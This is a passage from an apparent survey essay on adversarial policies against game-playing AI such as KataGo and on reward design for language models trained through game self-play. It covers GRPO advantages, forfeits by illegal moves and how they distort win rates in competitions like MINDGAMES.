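All three adversaries in the table used some form of the ring attack. An adversary for a slightly older KataGo used a different method, the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The adversary won 91% of games this way against a KataGo that searched 512 positions per move.

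The defences made attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the victim trained over nine rounds when the victim searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports a similar decline for another ring attack, which won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version at 4,096 positions per move and 27% at 65,536.

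Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one known attack takes little computing. In the nine-round training, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. They suggest that a victim might become safe if it could train against enough different attacks, which would require a faster way of finding them.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tried to supply that variety in advance by training an agent against many opponents. In Laser Tag, a small shooting game, an adversary needed almost twice as many steps to beat an agent trained with 80 opponents as to beat one trained by ordinary self-play. Training all 81 agents took about 81 times as much computation per step. In a simpler game with few possible strategies, training with two opponents protected the agent as well as training with 16.

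More recent work looks for weaknesses in other ways. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* adapts the adversary's reward during training and concentrates on moments when a mistake would harm the victim most. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MADRID, a method that searches, without training an adversary, for varied game situations in which the victim does badly.

Team games make it harder to tell why the victims failed. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises an earlier attack in which the adversary controlled one team member. The team may have failed because it lost a partner, not because the adversary did anything clever. Making one member act at random was enough to raise the failure rate sharply.

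In team Pommerman, an adversary that controlled the victim's partner could simply blow itself up. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage and prevent it by restricting the adversary to policies that would be the best response to at least one possible partner. This rules out a partner that blows itself up for no reason, but still allows one that plays a sensible plan the victim can't follow, and the victim can learn from that failure.

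### What does the win rate measure?

Under the rules of Go, the adversary's wins are as valid as any others. Human players also study their opponents and steer games towards positions that those opponents handle badly. The ring attack is a real strategy that people can learn. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against an independent KataGo bot. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another strong program, which it had not trained against.

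The adversary's moves also caused its wins, so better credit assignment would only reinforce them, as with the distant move in tic-tac-toe.

The adversary wins 97% of its games against KataGo, which beats professionals, but loses to amateurs who would have no chance against KataGo. A single rating for each player can't describe this circle. Elo rates a player who usually beats a strong opponent above that opponent, so a rating based only on the adversary's games against KataGo would place it about 600 points above KataGo.

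Averaging over several opponents helps only if they differ. Suppose the adversary wins 97% of its games against KataGo and any version that shares KataGo's weakness, but loses every game to other players. Against KataGo and nine other kinds of player, its average win rate is about 10%. Against one other player and nine versions of KataGo with the weakness, it is about 87%. Unlike the average, a table of win rates by opponent shows in both cases that the adversary beats only players with that weakness.

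Even a varied set of existing opponents can miss a weakness that nobody has looked for. A stricter test trains a new opponent to beat the finished agent. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) reports that card-game agents closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against opponents trained this way. The test used only one training run per agent, so part of the gap may be luck. A failed attack also doesn't prove that the agent is safe, because a longer or better one might succeed.

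This test can overrate passive agents. *GARIP* (2026), a study of self-play, warns that an agent can look robust merely by being passive, so the study added board games such as Hex and Othello, where passivity offers no such protection. The problem matters in Pommerman because an agent that hid well enough to tie every game would hold the new opponent to a 0% win rate and look impossible to exploit, without ever having beaten anyone. The test results therefore also need to include the wins the agent earned itself.

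## Do language models trained on games meet the same problems?

A language model plays a game by writing text, usually some reasoning followed by a move. If the model names an occupied square or uses the wrong format, many game programs end the game and give the opponent the win. The opponent then gets the same reward as if it had won by playing well, as happens to a Pommerman agent when its rival walks into the flames of the rival's own bomb.

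### One result for thousands of words

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game and a trading game. One model plays both sides. Each action is a whole response, made of many tokens, the words or parts of words that a model writes one at a time. The only reward is +1, 0 or -1 at the end. In game $G$, the player in seat $p$ gets the advantage

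$$A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

Here $R_p$ is the result and $b_{G,p}$ is a running average of past results for that game and seat. Every token the player wrote during the game gets the same advantage. By the end of training, an average game had 9.6 moves with about 2,000 tokens of reasoning per move, so a single result determined the updates for about 19,000 tokens. Tokens in the same response depend heavily on one another, so the noise is smaller than you would expect from that number.

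Each seat needs its own baseline because the seats aren't equally good. Late in training, the model won 62% of games against its own copy when it played first. Without separate baselines, the model stopped reasoning and wrote only its move, and its score on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12%. Liu and colleagues attribute this collapse to noisy updates.

At the start of training, games lasted 1.7 moves on average. Winning tic-tac-toe takes at least five moves, so many of these games probably ended with an illegal move, although Liu and colleagues don't give the cause. If so, many of the model's early wins were false positives. Self-play would gradually remove them, since both players learn the rules. After 128 training steps, games lasted 7.6 moves on average.

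### When four games end alike

PPO normally uses a critic to estimate values. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) explains that training a critic can be expensive and unstable, which led researchers to develop group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO has no critic. It makes several attempts at the same task and compares their results. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) writes the advantage of attempt $k$ as

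$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's results, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a model plays four games from the same starting position, scoring 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

| Results | Advantage of each win | Advantage of each loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 wins | 0 | |
| 3 wins, 1 loss | +0.58 | -1.73 |
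| 2 wins, 2 losses | +1.00 | -1.00 |
| 1 win, 3 losses | +1.73 | -0.58 |
| 4 losses | | 0 |

If all four games in a group have the same result, the model learns nothing from them. A beginner that wins 1% of its games loses all four in 96% of groups. At a win rate of 50%, only one group in eight has four identical results, which is an argument for self-play.

Lucky wins can distort these comparisons. If the only win in a group came from the opponent's illegal move, that game gets an advantage of +1.73, and the model learns to avoid what it did in the other three, even if it played them better. If a group has one earned win and three wins by forfeit, the earned win gets an advantage of 0. If the model had lost those three games instead, the earned win would have received +1.73.

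### Credit for single turns

GiGPO, a method from 2025, also compares actions that a model took from the same state in different attempts. If two tic-tac-toe games reach the same board and the model wins after taking the centre but loses after taking a corner, the centre gets more credit. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) warns that attempts can reach the same state after making different progress, so the comparison may credit an action for progress made before it. In a game with an opponent, the comparison can also credit an action for a forfeit that came after it.

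*VETTA* (2026) brings back the critic and estimates values for both whole responses and single tokens. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 84.9% of puzzles in Sokoban, a box-pushing game, with sparse rewards and 80.7% with dense ones. Denser rewards didn't help here, but Sokoban has no opponent whose mistakes could produce a lucky win.

*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) trains models on chess with two kinds of reward. The sparse reward is 1 if the model finds the best move and 0 otherwise, while the dense reward is the chance of winning after the move, estimated by an expert network. Both rewards arrive immediately after a single move, so this design doesn't test learning from the result of a whole game. None of these studies compares rewards based on the final result with denser rewards in full games against an opponent, a comparison Chen and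 colleagues made for Lux.

The closest case comes from *MINDGAMES* (2026), a report on a competition for language-model agents. A team called In2AI trained a model with 8 billion parameters and changed the rewards in several ways:

- In Colonel Blotto, where two players secretly divide troops among three battlefields, the reward depended on the share of rounds won.
- A response that broke the rules received a penalty.
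- When a game ended early, the program worked out which player was responsible.
- Training left out moves whose effects never became visible, such as a valid clue in the word game Codenames whose recipient then replied in the wrong format.

The model came first in the three-game track, even in the division that allowed much larger models such as GPT-5. But In2AI also chose its training opponents carefully and adjusted the model's settings for each game, so the ranking doesn't show how much the rewards contributed.

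### How games score an illegal move

The consequences of an illegal move vary widely. The table compares the rules for MINDGAMES, the Kaggle platform described in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark *SPIN-Bench* (2025) and the self-play training method *MARSHAL* (2025).

| Source | Game | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *MINDGAMES* | Colonel Blotto | Loss after two invalid actions in a row |
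| *MINDGAMES* | Codenames | An illegal clue ends the game at once |
| *MINDGAMES* | Prisoner's dilemma | The program replaces the action with "cooperate" |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | Chess | Loss after four failed attempts at a move |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | Poker | Check or fold after two illegal actions in a row |
| *SPIN-Bench* | Tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, chess | Loss after ten illegal moves in one turn |
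| *MARSHAL* | All training games | The game ends with a penalty of 10 |

SPIN-Bench allowed models ten attempts per turn, and almost none lost through illegal moves. Such losses can be very common under stricter rules. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in Kaggle's chess competition.

Newer models forfeit less, but the rate still depends on the model and on what it can observe. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested twelve models on Chinese chess. GPT-5.5 forfeited at most 0.6% of trials through invalid or missing moves. Mistral Large 3 forfeited 1.1% in the standard setting and 93.8% when the benchmark restricted what it could observe. Several models rarely forfeited but also rarely won.

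Retries help only if the model doesn't repeat its mistake. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) measured how a record of a failed move changes the probability that a model repeats it. The record made moves from a fixed set of failures more likely on average, but it lowered the probability of mistakes that the model itself was inclined to make. The second result is more relevant to retries in a real game.

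### How many wins are unearned?

MINDGAMES reports how often each leading model's opponents forfeited. Combining these counts with the win rates shows how the smaller models did in Colonel Blotto when nobody made an invalid move:

| Team | Games | Wins | Opponent forfeits | Win rate without forfeits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In2AI | 98 | 85 | 1 | 87% |
| STARS | 105 | 65 | 2 | 61% |
| RLGaming | 243 | 117 | 3 | 48% |
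| Corleone | 183 | 73 | 71 | 2% |

Corleone's model won 40% of its games, but only 2 of the 112 that both players completed without an error. Its other wins were equivalent to Pommerman's false positives. They seem to have come from a single opponent, because the opponent forfeits in the table add up to 77, and a model from the team Odyssean forfeited 77 of its 79 games.

Corleone's model might have beaten that opponent anyway. The competition's rating system gives little credit for beating a weak player, and it still placed the model far below the top three. A rating that accounts for opponents' strength can therefore limit the effect of lucky wins against one weak player, but it helps less when many players make errors.

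In Secret Mafia, a six-player game of hidden roles, the top-ranked small model made an error in 4 of its 130 games, while at least one other player made one in 129. Most of these errors didn't end the game, but 61 games ended because another player forfeited. Among the leading models, games that ended this way lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual 8 to 12. MINDGAMES concludes that the ranking mainly reflects which models survived other players' errors, and recommends reporting clean games separately.

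The figures for Codenames are harder to interpret. Another player's illegal clue ended 34 of the In2AI model's 69 games, and the model won 39 games in total. If it had won all 34, it would have won only 5 of the 31 games without errors, which is implausibly few for such a highly ranked model. Codenames is played by two teams of two, so the 34 games probably include some that ended on an illegal clue from the model's own partner, which would have made the model lose.

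### What happens without illegal moves

Lou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a program that checks the model's moves, much like the filter that blocks fatal moves in Pommerman. The program prevented every illegal move in tests on 145 text games. In 16 two-player games, Flash with the program won 56.3% of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. Flash's wins may include forfeits by Pro, which played without such a program.

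Limiting a language model to legal moves doesn't necessarily make it play well. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) tested two small language models on a new strategy game. When the models could answer freely, about 98% of their decisions were invalid, and they won no games. When they could choose only legal moves, they still did worse than a player that picked legal moves at random. One model won 5 of 50 games against that player, and the other won 1.

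*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) separates forfeits from play more clearly. It reports on a model with 1.5 billion parameters that was trained using GRPO, with rewards for single moves in a small board game, and then tested in full games. The untrained model forfeited 121 of 160 games. The trained model forfeited none of 154, and 77% of its moves in completed games were the best available. It lost 84 games, all because stronger models outplayed it.

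A heavy penalty for illegal moves, like MARSHAL's, is much safer than a heavy penalty for dying from one's own bomb in Pommerman. A player never needs an illegal move to win, so a model that learns to avoid them loses nothing useful, but a Pommerman agent that stops laying bombs can no longer attack.

Penalizing the player who forfeits leaves open what reward the other player should receive. If an opponent forfeits often, a model can win by making simple legal moves and waiting. Those wins add noise to training, and they also reward waiting if more ambitious moves put the model itself at risk. None of these studies measures the effect by training one model with wins by forfeit and another without them. The experiment should be easier than in Pommerman, because the program that checks the moves can always identify which player forfeited.
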